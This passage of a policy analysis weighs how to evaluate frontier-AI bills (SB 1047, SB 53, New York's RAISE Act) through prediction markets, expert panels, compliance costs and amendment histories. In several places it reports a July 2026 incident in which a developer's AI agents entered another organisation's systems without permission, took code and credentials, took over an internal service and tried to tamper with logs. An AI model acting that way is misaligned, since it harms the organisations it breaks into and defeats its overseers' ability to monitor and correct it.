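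The expected cost depends heavily on the model of lobbying. Kang (2015, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*) examined 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, and estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points on average. A change that small would reduce the expected cost from $60 billion to about $230 million. But more than 70 per cent of the policies Kang examined never got out of committee, while companies spent over $700 million lobbying on Waxman–Markey, so an average policy is a poor guide to Waxman–Markey. Even so, the gap between the two results is a good reason to treat $60 billion as a rough estimate.

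### Whether this would work for AI bills

Traders bet more heavily on SB 1047 than on Waxman–Markey. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* records a real-money market with 519 traders and $554,000 of trading. Some trades took place at 99.9 cents on the dollar, when the outcome was practically certain, so the total exaggerates how much information the market contained. The market was probably still active enough for Meng's method.

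Manifold's play-money market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047* put the chance of a veto at 77 per cent at one point in September 2024, with 17 per cent for a signature and 6 per cent for the bill becoming law without one. Manifold's odds of a veto had earlier been about 50 per cent, which the online discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* compared with a base rate of 15 per cent. The odds varied enough to compare with share prices.

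Share prices are harder to use than forecasts. Some researchers have measured how investors react to AI regulation, but there does not seem to be a study of SB 1047. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* examined share returns around the European Commission's proposal of the EU AI Act in April 2021. Companies with both a larger EU presence and faster hiring for AI jobs earned higher returns. Investors may have thought the rules would favour companies already well placed to comply. To estimate the effect of enactment from such a reaction, researchers also need to know how much the proposal raised the odds of a law.

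Other studies cover regulation more broadly. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measures how much companies discuss AI on calls with analysts and argues that uncertainty about regulation raises the return investors demand. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) tests whether companies' sensitivity to news about four kinds of AI risk affects their returns. Some peaks in that news came from the EU AI Act, American executive orders, state legislation and companies' voluntary commitments. Because the study combines so many policies in one measure, it cannot isolate the effect of a single bill.

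A study of SB 1047 would also lack share prices for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because none of them was listed in September 2024. Meng could estimate the effect on unlisted companies because 234 listed ones had lobbied on Waxman–Markey, enough to show how lobbying spending rose with the money at stake. But SB 1047 would have directly affected only a handful of listed developers. A later bill will be easier to study if more of the leading developers have listed by then.

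The publicly traded developers, such as Alphabet and Meta, earn most of their money from businesses other than AI development. Suppose a bill would cost a $2 trillion company $1 billion, or 0.05 per cent of its value. A 50-percentage-point rise in the bill's chance of passing should then lower the company's shares by 0.025 per cent. If the shares typically move by 1.5 per cent a day for other reasons, the noise is 60 times as large as the effect. Researchers studying SB 1047 could not reduce this noise by averaging over thousands of companies, as Meng could.

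News about AI can also move both the odds and the share price. If a developer's agents broke into another company while a bill was pending, the bill would become more likely to pass and the developer's shares would probably fall. A regression would then wrongly count the loss from the break-in as an effect of the bill. The safest days to study are those on which the odds moved for purely political reasons, such as the day Graham withdrew. Newsom's veto was also political, but he issued it on a Sunday, so investors could not react until Monday, when they were also reacting to the rest of the weekend's news.

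Even a perfect study of share prices would leave out most of what SB 1047 was meant to achieve. If the bill would have made developers spend $10 billion on precautions, their shares would have fallen by about the same amount whether those precautions prevented $100 billion of damage to other people or none. Meng and Rode could fill this gap with a published estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but there is no accepted estimate of the damage from a badly supervised AI agent.

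### Forecasts for each outcome

Researchers can ask forecasters about safety directly, with one question for if the governor signs the bill and another for if it fails. Manifold's users wrote several conditional questions about SB 1047. One was whether, if the bill passed, at least two AI organisations would significantly shift their operations out of California and give the bill as their reason. Traders put the chance at 12 per cent, so they mostly doubted the predictions of an exodus. Another was whether the law would cover models from more than ten organisations in 2029. It stood at 55 per cent with 13 traders, and resolved as "N/A" after the veto.

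These questions cover only one side of the comparison. Manifold also listed a question on whether AI would cause $500 million of damage by the end of 2026 if SB 1047 became law. To estimate the bill's effect, someone would have had to ask the same question for a veto and subtract one answer from the other. A usable pair might have read:

- If SB 1047 becomes law by 30 September 2024, will an outside organisation confirm before 1 January 2027 that a frontier developer's AI agent entered its systems without permission?
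- If SB 1047 does not become law by 30 September 2024, will an outside organisation confirm the same thing before the same date?

The confirmation should come from the victim, so that the bill's own reporting duty does not affect the answer. The question should also specify the text of the bill. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session* excluded a version so weak that it "essentially does nothing", which left the question's author to decide how weak that was. The real-money market had clearer terms and allowed for the legislature overriding a veto. For later events, a good model is Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028*, which counts only a federal statute that displaces major provisions of SB 53 and excludes executive orders and court rulings. Careful wording does not attract traders, however, and this question had only one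 trader and a price of 50 per cent.

Thin trading is especially damaging to conditional forecasts. Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* combined the bill's fate with whether Meta would release its Llama 4 model openly. At one point, its 16 traders had produced these odds:

| | Llama 4 is open | Llama 4 is not open |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 4% | 4% |
| SB 1047 does not become law | 71% | 21% |

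The chance of an open release is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 50 per cent, if the bill becomes law, and 71 ÷ (71 + 21), or 77 per cent, if it does not. This 27-point difference is a fragile estimate of how much less likely SB 1047 would have made an open release. Moving a single percentage point from "not open" to "open" in the top row would raise the first figure from 50 to 63 per cent and remove almost half of the apparent effect. Traders had little reason to correct a one-point error, because they thought the bill would probably fail.

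### Why conditional prices can mislead about causes

Even with thousands of well-informed traders, the difference between the two prices may not be the bill's effect. A trader pricing the "if signed" question has to consider why the governor would sign. Newsom might have been more likely to sign after an alarming discovery about AI, and the same discovery would have made later accidents more likely.

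The following made-up figures show how large the error can be, assuming the bill reduces the risk of a serious break-in by a fifth in every case.

| Before the governor decides | Chance of this | Chance he signs | Risk of a break-in if he signs | Risk if he vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence emerges | 20% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| No such evidence emerges | 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The governor signs with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24 per cent, and in two thirds of those cases he has seen alarming evidence. The correct "if signed" price is therefore ⅔ × 40 + ⅓ × 8, or about 29 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of vetoes follow alarming evidence, so the correct "if vetoed" price is about 12 per cent. The bill lowers the average risk from 18 per cent to 14.4 per cent, but subtracting one price from the other would suggest that it raises the risk by 17 points.

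Asking the question later reduces the error. On the day before the governor's deadline, most of the evidence that might sway him is already public, so his decision reveals less about the state of the world. The question's wording can also control for the most likely common causes of his decision and the outcome, for instance by applying only if no major AI accident happens before he decides. Neither change removes the error entirely, because a governor may have private information or may act on a judgement about AI that turns out to be right.

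### Asking experts

A panel of experts can answer the causal question directly. The organiser can ask them what would follow if the governor let the bill become law and everything before that day stayed the same. This is close to Lewis's method. A betting market cannot offer the same question, because nobody could settle the bets. But experts on a panel, unlike bettors, lose no money if they are careless or partisan.

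Structured elicitation is meant to reduce errors in expert judgement. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, experts answer privately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The mathematician Roger Cooke added a test in which experts answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and the estimates of those who do badly get less weight. An expert who gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure, is overconfident if only five contain it.

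For an AI bill, the test questions could be about how many developers had published a safety protocol by a certain date, or how often they had changed one. The panel should include engineers who have tested for dangerous capabilities, since few lawyers or economists know how a sandbox fails. It should also include opponents of the bill.

For each question, every expert should estimate the probability both with and without the bill. One might put the risk of a break-in at 50 per cent without the bill and 40 per cent with it, while another might say 10 and 8 per cent. They disagree widely about the risk but agree that the bill would reduce it by a fifth. If one group estimated the risk without the bill and another estimated it with the bill, differences between the groups could easily hide that agreement.

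### What to record for the next bill

A legislature's research office or a university institute could, at little cost, record the daily odds of enactment for any bill based on California's November recommendations, starting the day the bill is introduced. It could then ask traders and experts a short list of paired questions.

| Outcome, asked for both "if the bill becomes law in 2027" and "if it does not" | What would settle it |
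|---|---|
| An outside auditor has checked whether OpenAI follows its safety framework by the end of 2028 | A signed statement from the auditor |
| A developer stops an internal test during 2028 because of a safety warning | The developer's records, which an evaluator has inspected |
| An outside organisation confirms during 2028 that a developer's agent entered its systems without permission | A statement from that organisation |
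| A leading developer moves its headquarters out of California by the end of 2029 | Company filings |

Experts should answer when the bill is introduced, after any major amendment, and just before the governor decides. The organiser should keep every version of their answers with the text of the bill they were judging. Before the vote, developers could also say in writing what the bill would make them do differently and what that would cost. They would have some incentive to exaggerate, but if the bill passed, researchers could compare the statements with what the companies did.

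Once the governor has acted, the organiser can score the half of each question that applies. If the bill fails and a break-in follows, an expert who gave it a 50 per cent chance has a squared error of (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25, while one who gave it 10 per cent has an error of 0.81. A single event is weak evidence of anyone's skill, so the list would need to be longer than four questions. Nobody can score the other half, but experts who do well over many questions deserve more weight on it.

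## Estimate the costs the bill would have imposed

Share prices and betting markets provide little evidence of what SB 1047 would have cost, so an analyst has to test the critics' predictions one by one. Like the advocates' claims, each prediction needs a stated outcome, a comparison case and a reason to think the bill would have caused that outcome.

### What the critics predicted

According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI predicted that regulating AI development rather than misuse would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive. OpenAI (2024) warned in a letter to Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told him that the bill would hinder investment.

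In an opinion article for Fortune, Li (2024) predicted that the bill would hurt small companies, universities and open-source developers most, and that fear of liability would make developers defensive. After the veto, Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, argued that slowing AI work on drugs and rare diseases would lead to more deaths. A year later, critics of SB 53 complained about needless paperwork, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, but SB 1047 would have required more documents. The last prediction in the table comes from Newsom's veto message.

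| Prediction | Who made it | What we would expect to see if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Developers leave California | OpenAI | Companies move staff or headquarters and give the law as their reason |
| Open-weight models (those anyone can download) suffer | Li | Developers stop publishing the weights of large models, or others stop building on them |
| Start-ups and universities carry heavy burdens | Li | Small organisations meet the size tests, or lose models they rely on |
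| Liability deters useful releases | Li, Bailey | Lawyers block products that tests found to be safe |
| Safety work turns into paperwork | Opponents of SB 53 | Safety staff spend more time on filings and less on testing |
| The threshold misses dangerous smaller models | Newsom | Models below 10^26 operations have dangerous abilities |

The final bill's text is enough to refute two further claims. Transformer reported that opponents had misleadingly warned that developers could go to jail for misuse of their products, but lawmakers removed the bill's only criminal penalty, for perjury, in August 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta objected to licensing, but the final bill did not require a licence.

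### How many developers and models it would have covered

In May 2025, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, or about 10 if growth was slow and about 80 if it was fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected between 45 and 148 models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

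Actual counts are out of date, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. An Epoch AI list that ends around mid-2025 includes only two models above 10^26 operations: Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok-3 came out seven months before the legislature passed SB 53. If Bauer-Kahan meant that no company had crossed the 10^26 threshold by then, she was probably wrong.

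Epoch's projection leaves out models that SB 1047 could have covered but developers never announce, such as the research model in the July breach. It also includes models that cost less than $100 million to train, which the bill would have exempted. Suppose a newer chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Then $100 million pays for 40 million chip-hours, or 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be exempt. In his 2024 blog post *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz predicted that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, and that the cost test would then decide which models the bill covered.

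The bill would have covered far fewer developers than models. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five had probably trained a covered model by late 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, but some of them, such as Cohere and Magic, may never have spent $100 million on one training run. A few Chinese developers might also qualify. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is 5 to 12 developers and 10 to 40 models. The lower half of each range is more likely if computing has become much cheaper.

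### Start-ups, universities and open models

On these figures, SB 1047 would have placed no direct duties on universities or on almost any start-up, because they do not spend $100 million on computing power for a single model. But the bill had no revenue test, so a start-up that had raised $1 billion and sold nothing could have owed the same duties as Google. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that SB 53 was amended to add a revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups. Lawmakers later raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

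Li's stronger argument was that the bill would do indirect harm. She feared that developers would stop building on open models if the original developer had to be able to shut them down, and that universities would lose tools they could not afford to replace. But the final bill required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. Epoch's mid-2025 list also has no open-weight model above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Epoch's preliminary figure for the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth was 5.2 × 10^25. SB 1047 would have covered few open models, if any, in its first months.

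The bill could have affected larger open models later. It held the original developer responsible for any fine-tune that cost less than $10 million, and anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A company might therefore have decided not to release the weights of a very capable model. Whether withholding them does harm on balance depends on the model. Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill, argued that open models carry risks of irreversible harm, so an analyst should estimate the lost uses and the prevented misuse separately. By September 2026, OpenAI was arguing that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. If so, the bill would not have covered most of them.

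### Departures and withheld products

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat to leave California a "tired argument" because the bill would have applied to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. This is a good answer to the claim that companies would move to escape the law, but it is less convincing about founders who might have started their next company elsewhere because they disliked the state's politics.

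SB 53 provides the closest evidence. Eleven months after it took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still based in San Francisco. New York's law offers no evidence yet because it does not take effect until January 2027.

European experience suggests companies are more likely to withhold a product than to move. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training, which SB 1047 did not regulate. Withholding a model from California would also have been a poor way to avoid SB 1047, because many of the bill's duties applied before and during training, and much of that work takes place in California.

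OpenAI delayed some of its work in 2026, but not because of a statute. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. If SB 1047 had been in force, critics would probably have blamed it for these delays. An analyst estimating a law's costs should therefore first ask which delays the company would have chosen anyway.

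### What compliance would have cost

OpenAI has described the cost of its new safeguards without giving a figure. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that tighter security for training and testing had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The safeguards also use computing power that could have gone to other work.

Slowing development would probably cost a developer much more than paperwork. Suppose SB 1047 had required a developer to hire 30 more people at $500,000 each and to pay $5 million for an audit. That is $20 million a year, or 4 per cent of a $500 million training run. A two-week delay to a product that earns $300 million a month would postpone about $150 million of revenue, though the company would permanently lose only part of it. These figures are invented, but they show why the total depends mostly on whether a law slows development.

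Isolated test systems and constant monitoring are expensive, but they are also the measures most likely to have prevented the July breach. Advocates who say SB 1047 would have made OpenAI adopt them earlier therefore have to count their cost. Critics cannot blame the bill for delaying research if they also say it would have produced only paperwork. If the bill had a 10 per cent chance of making OpenAI spend $200 million on extra precautions, the expected cost of those precautions was $20 million.

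Companies also pay more when states' rules differ. When California passed its two audit laws in September 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the state was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 1047 would have raised the same problem earlier, since its audits would have begun when no other state had any. A company that had to satisfy California, Illinois and the EU separately might have paid for three sets of tests with the same findings.

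Nobody has published figures on how safety staff divide their time, so the prediction about paperwork is hard to test. A useful test would compare the hours a developer's safety team spends on legal filings before and after Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028.

### Why a cheap SB 53 does not show that SB 1047 would have been cheap

Supporters of stricter rules can cite the fact that SB 53 took effect without obvious damage to the industry, but this is little evidence of what SB 1047's stricter duties would have cost. SB 53 left out those duties, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, and required little that the largest companies were not already doing. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it explained that it had endorsed SB 53 partly because the law left developers free to choose their own safeguards.

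According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers dropped SB 53's own audit requirement, which would have started in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns. Developers already met the requirements that remained, so the small burden of SB 53 is not evidence that SB 1047's stricter requirements would have imposed a small burden too.

The Illinois audits will be a better test, but the industry will have changed from the one SB 1047 would have regulated. Developers in 2028 will have more money, more experienced auditors and several years of practice in writing safety frameworks.

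### Liability

Liability is the hardest cost to estimate because it depends on rare accidents, on how courts would have read a new law, and on how much companies fear being sued. Negligence law already applied to AI companies, so the cost to estimate is what SB 1047 would have added to existing liability. Bailey's comparison of the bill to punishing car manufacturers for accidents is weak, because courts already hold manufacturers liable for accidents caused by defects in their cars, and SB 1047's penalties required the developer to have violated the law.

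Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that leads to a $10 billion claim. If the victims have a 50 per cent chance of winning under existing law, the developer's expected cost is $5 million a year. A safety protocol published under the bill would give victims a standard to hold the developer to, which might raise their chance of winning to 60 per cent. The expected cost would then be $6 million a year, $1 million more than without the bill.

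Critics can fairly reply that companies do not always act on expected costs. A board might cancel a product to avoid even a very small chance of losing a case that could ruin the company. The loss would then fall mostly on people who would have used the product, and the public would probably never hear about the cancellation. Li's prediction of defensive behaviour is therefore plausible but almost impossible to check from outside.

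Bailey's argument about lost lives has the same structure as the argument for the bill. Advocates multiply a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe by an enormous harm, and Bailey multiplies a possible delay by the value of future medicines. Both arguments can be right, but both need numerical estimates, and Bailey does not estimate how long SB 1047 would have delayed any medical use of AI. The bill did not regulate drug discovery, so any delay would have had to come from slower development of the largest models.

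### Whether the threshold missed dangerous models

Newsom's objection that smaller models might be just as dangerous has held up better than most of the critics' predictions. OpenAI's o3, which outscored most expert virologists on a test, may well have fallen below SB 1047's threshold. Epoch has no estimate for o3, but thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Reinforcement learning would have added to o3's total, but SB 1047 had no clear rule for counting it.

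OpenAI also stopped making each flagship model much larger than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was about a hundred times larger than its predecessor, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. GPT-5 broke the trend in 2025, so in its first year in force the bill might not have covered OpenAI's leading model.

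By late 2026 the gap mattered most for open models, which no one can withdraw once they are public. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the best open models, led by the Chinese model GLM-5.3, were six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. An earlier model in the same family, GLM-4-Plus, took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. If GLM-5.3 also stayed below 10^26, then a model that SB 1047 would not have covered had reached a level of hacking ability that alarmed people when closed models reached it only months before.

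A size threshold can still give regulators some months to prepare if the largest models usually develop dangerous abilities first. The models in the July breach probably exceeded the threshold. The objection was as much an argument for a broader law as for a veto.

SB 1047 would have been harder to correct than SB 53. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million test, so the agency could not have extended the bill to a dangerous model that cost $20 million. SB 53 has no cost test, and the California Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

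### Why OpenAI changed its position

In August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI (2025) warned him that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". The company lobbied against SB 53 and supported it only after it became law. The Next Web reported that on 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

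OpenAI says the evidence changed. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote in September that the company was supporting some California bills it had not endorsed before because of a "recent jump in capabilities". The August request fits this explanation because it addressed a danger OpenAI had just experienced and SB 53 did not clearly cover. OpenAI had also accepted delays to its research.

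Public pressure probably affected the timing of the request, which came a month after OpenAI disclosed the breach and 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. But pressure over the breach cannot explain the whole change. OpenAI had already supported the Illinois bill, and *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed its role. OpenAI's staff knew by then that agents had taken over one of its internal services, so private alarm could have played a part.

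OpenAI may have wanted a rule that would burden its rivals more. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could create a "moat" around established companies if the rules eventually applied to smaller ones. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and in September Lehane asked Congress to exempt start-ups and small developers. The explanation is more plausible for large rivals, because once OpenAI had paid for monitoring, it had a reason to want Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to pay for it too. Kimura thought the rules could protect OpenAI's position and still be necessary, and the evidence fits that view best.

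The request is weak evidence of whether OpenAI was wrong to oppose SB 1047, because it did not include the bill's yearly audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases or penalties tied to training costs. OpenAI's support for the Illinois law is better evidence, because that law requires audits. OpenAI evidently thinks it can afford them now, though it might have found them a heavier burden in 2024.

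### A ledger of the predictions

| Prediction | Standing in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold misses dangerous smaller models | Supported | o3 probably fell below it |
| Universities and most start-ups carry direct burdens | Contradicted | They do not spend $100 million on one model |
| Developers must shut down other people's copies of open models | Contradicted | The final text covered only copies the developer controlled |
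| Large open-weight models become rarer | Untestable | The bill would have covered few or none in 2025, but perhaps more later |
| Developers leave California | Untestable; no support from SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic stayed, but under a lighter law |
| Safety work turns into paperwork | Untestable | Developers do not publish how safety staff spend their time |
| Liability deters useful releases | Untestable | Cancelled products rarely become public |

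## Value the clauses that amendments removed or delayed

One of the critics' predictions failed because legislators had already acted on it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047's shutdown duty would make it harder to publish open models. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) limited the duty to copies that the developer controls. Amendments like this make a bill less burdensome, but others remove the clauses that would have done the most good. An analyst should judge a weakened law against the same law with the lost clause restored, rather than against no law.

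### How to compare two versions

The analyst starts by putting the two texts side by side and listing every change, including those that made the bill stronger. For each lost clause, the analyst then asks whether another clause, or another law, does the same work. Only the remaining difference counts as a loss:

Loss = V(law with the clause) − V(law as passed)

Clauses can't always be valued one at a time. Suppose a law is worth 40 points with neither yearly audits nor a rule that safety protocols must be specific. It is worth 45 with only the audits, 50 with only the rule, and 70 with both, because an auditor can do little with a vague protocol. Removing the audits from the full law loses 20 points, and removing the rule loses 25. Removing both loses 30, which is less than the 45 you get by adding the separate losses. When one set of amendments cuts several related clauses, it is safer to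 value them together.

### SB 1047 from March to August 2024

SB 1047's best-known concessions date from August 2024, but by June legislators had already removed two clauses that bear on later events. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform similarly on common benchmarks. Legislators later dropped the performance test and added the $100 million cost test. Newsom then vetoed the bill partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The March definition would have partly answered that objection, but it would still have missed small specialised models that did badly on general benchmarks.

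The March version also barred developers from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that its hazardous capabilities would be used to cause critical harm. The final bill banned only use and release, and it exempted reasonable testing. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July 2026 breach, so only a ban on training was likely to cover it. But that ban would have applied only if OpenAI had expected harm on the scale of $500 million, which is doubtful.

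In June the Assembly committee strengthened the bill in several ways. Its amendments removed an exemption for developers who certified, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. They also closed a loophole that let a developer escape most duties by copying a model onto different hardware. From 2028, developers would have needed an accredited auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The 3 July version required a yearly audit instead, according to the California Legislature's digest.

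Calvin, who was then working for one of the bill's sponsors, listed the next round of changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares the text before August with the final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and its last column is a judgement.

| Subject | Before August 2024 | Final text | Remaining difference |
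|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division reviews yearly certifications and advises the attorney general | An existing agency writes audit rules and guidance; the attorney general receives the filings | Moderate loss |
| Fines where there is no harm or imminent threat | Available | Not available, though court orders are | Moderate loss |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Small to moderate loss |
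| False certifications | Perjury | Existing law on false filings | Small loss |
| Yearly audits | From 2028 | From 2026 | Two years gained |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions | Gain |

With the Division removed, no technical specialists would have had the specific job of reading developers' filings. If OpenAI had reported on 8 July 2026 that agents had taken over an internal service, specialists might have seen the danger sooner than the attorney general's lawyers. But they could not have stopped the tests on their own, and they could have helped only if the state had hired them by then.

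Critics exaggerated what the attorney general lost. The final text allowed fines for violations that posed an imminent threat, and court orders even when no harm had occurred. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, wrote that the state could now sue only after a model had caused harm, and compared this to holding an oil company responsible for bad drilling practices only after a spill. Anthropic (2024) worried instead that the power to seek orders before any harm was still "a vector for overreach".

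The amendments removed the power to fine a developer for careless practices that had not yet hurt or threatened anyone. Losing this power would not have affected a fine for the July breach, because the agents had stolen property by then. The power could have helped only if fear of a fine had made OpenAI more careful in May or June. That fear would have had little effect unless OpenAI expected the state to find out about careless practices.

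Some deletions changed almost nothing. The July version, as described by Foley & Lardner (2024), let a court order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model. The final text no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion, but it still allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate".

The change of standard is harder to value. "Reasonable assurance" is about how confident a developer can be that a model is safe, while "reasonable care" is about how the developer behaves. A developer that took every sensible precaution but got inconclusive test results could meet the care standard and still fail the assurance standard. The stricter wording might have made it harder for OpenAI to defend restarting its hacking tests on 7 July. But it might also have been impossible to satisfy, since nobody yet knew how to prove that a frontier model was safe. A court might then have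 read it as requiring little more than reasonable care.

California's negligence law already required ordinary care, so the new wording added less to existing law than the old wording did. Anthropic still saw a benefit because the bill would have tied a company's liability to the quality of its safety protocol.

The August changes won over some critics but not the most important ones. Anthropic had offered in July to support the bill if legislators amended it. It judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and its own proposals, and cautiously approved of it. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the political scientist Christian Grose said some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said they were "more about optics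 than substance".

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both members of Congress from California, welcomed the new public reporting but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto a week after the changes (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

The Senate passed the stronger May version 32–1 but the amended bill only 29–9. The drop doesn't show that the concessions backfired, because Li, Pelosi and OpenAI came out against the bill only in August, after the first vote. The concessions may also have helped despite the veto. For example, they may have raised the chance of a signature from 20 to 35 per cent, which would still have left a veto more likely.

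### The audit clause in SB 53

SB 53 included a yearly audit requirement for less than two months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed it for the hearing on 16 July 2025, following advice on outside assessment from Newsom's working group. The committee set the start date for 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The amendments of 5 September removed the requirement.

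The September analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Anthropic as a supporter and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet were listed as opposed unless legislators amended the bill further. The analysis warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Transformer thought OpenAI's complaint about stifling innovation looked even weaker without audits in the bill. The Assembly passed the bill 57–7 on 12 September and the Senate passed it 29–8 the next day, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

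The lost audit clause is worth less than its prominence suggests. It could not have affected anything before 2030, including the July 2026 breach. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from January 2028, so by 2030 the same companies should already have an auditor. California has therefore mainly lost a second audit, with results sent to its own attorney general, and some protection if Illinois repeals or weakens its law. A fixed date might also have encouraged auditing firms to start hiring sooner.

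Less noticed changes to SB 53 mattered more in July 2026. The July 2025 version counted a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property". The final law left out the damage to money or property. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, but they took private code and credentials from Hugging Face, so there is a good case that the earlier wording would have made the breach reportable.

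The earlier version also covered a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, without requiring "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought that requirement was the hardest to meet. Investigators later found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs.

Even so, the earlier wording would not have warned Hugging Face. It gave developers 15 days to report, so counting from the alert on 27 June, a report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. The wording would have been useful afterwards, because it would have required the developer to give the attorney general an account by 4 August.

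The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also made developers' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential, whereas the July version would have made them public with redactions. That is a loss because the assessments could have shown outsiders how OpenAI thought about models it never planned to release, although OpenAI could have written them in general terms.

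### The RAISE Act from June 2025 to March 2026

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it in the new year, as New York governors often do.

| | Version passed in June 2025 | Law after the March 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Main size test | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
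| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Incidents to report | Those giving evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | A narrower class, close to SB 53's |
| Time to report | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* had contrasted New York's 72-hour deadline with the 15 days in SB 53. The amendments kept New York's advantage of a shorter deadline.

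SB 53 already makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, so New York's later start changes little on that point. The main losses are the ban on risky releases, the larger penalties and the wider reporting duty. The reporting duty is the most relevant to the July 2026 breach. Under the original timetable, it would have applied from about March 2026, four months earlier. Its wording also avoided a weakness in SB 1047 by requiring that an event give evidence of an increased risk, so an event could count even if it only revealed an existing danger.

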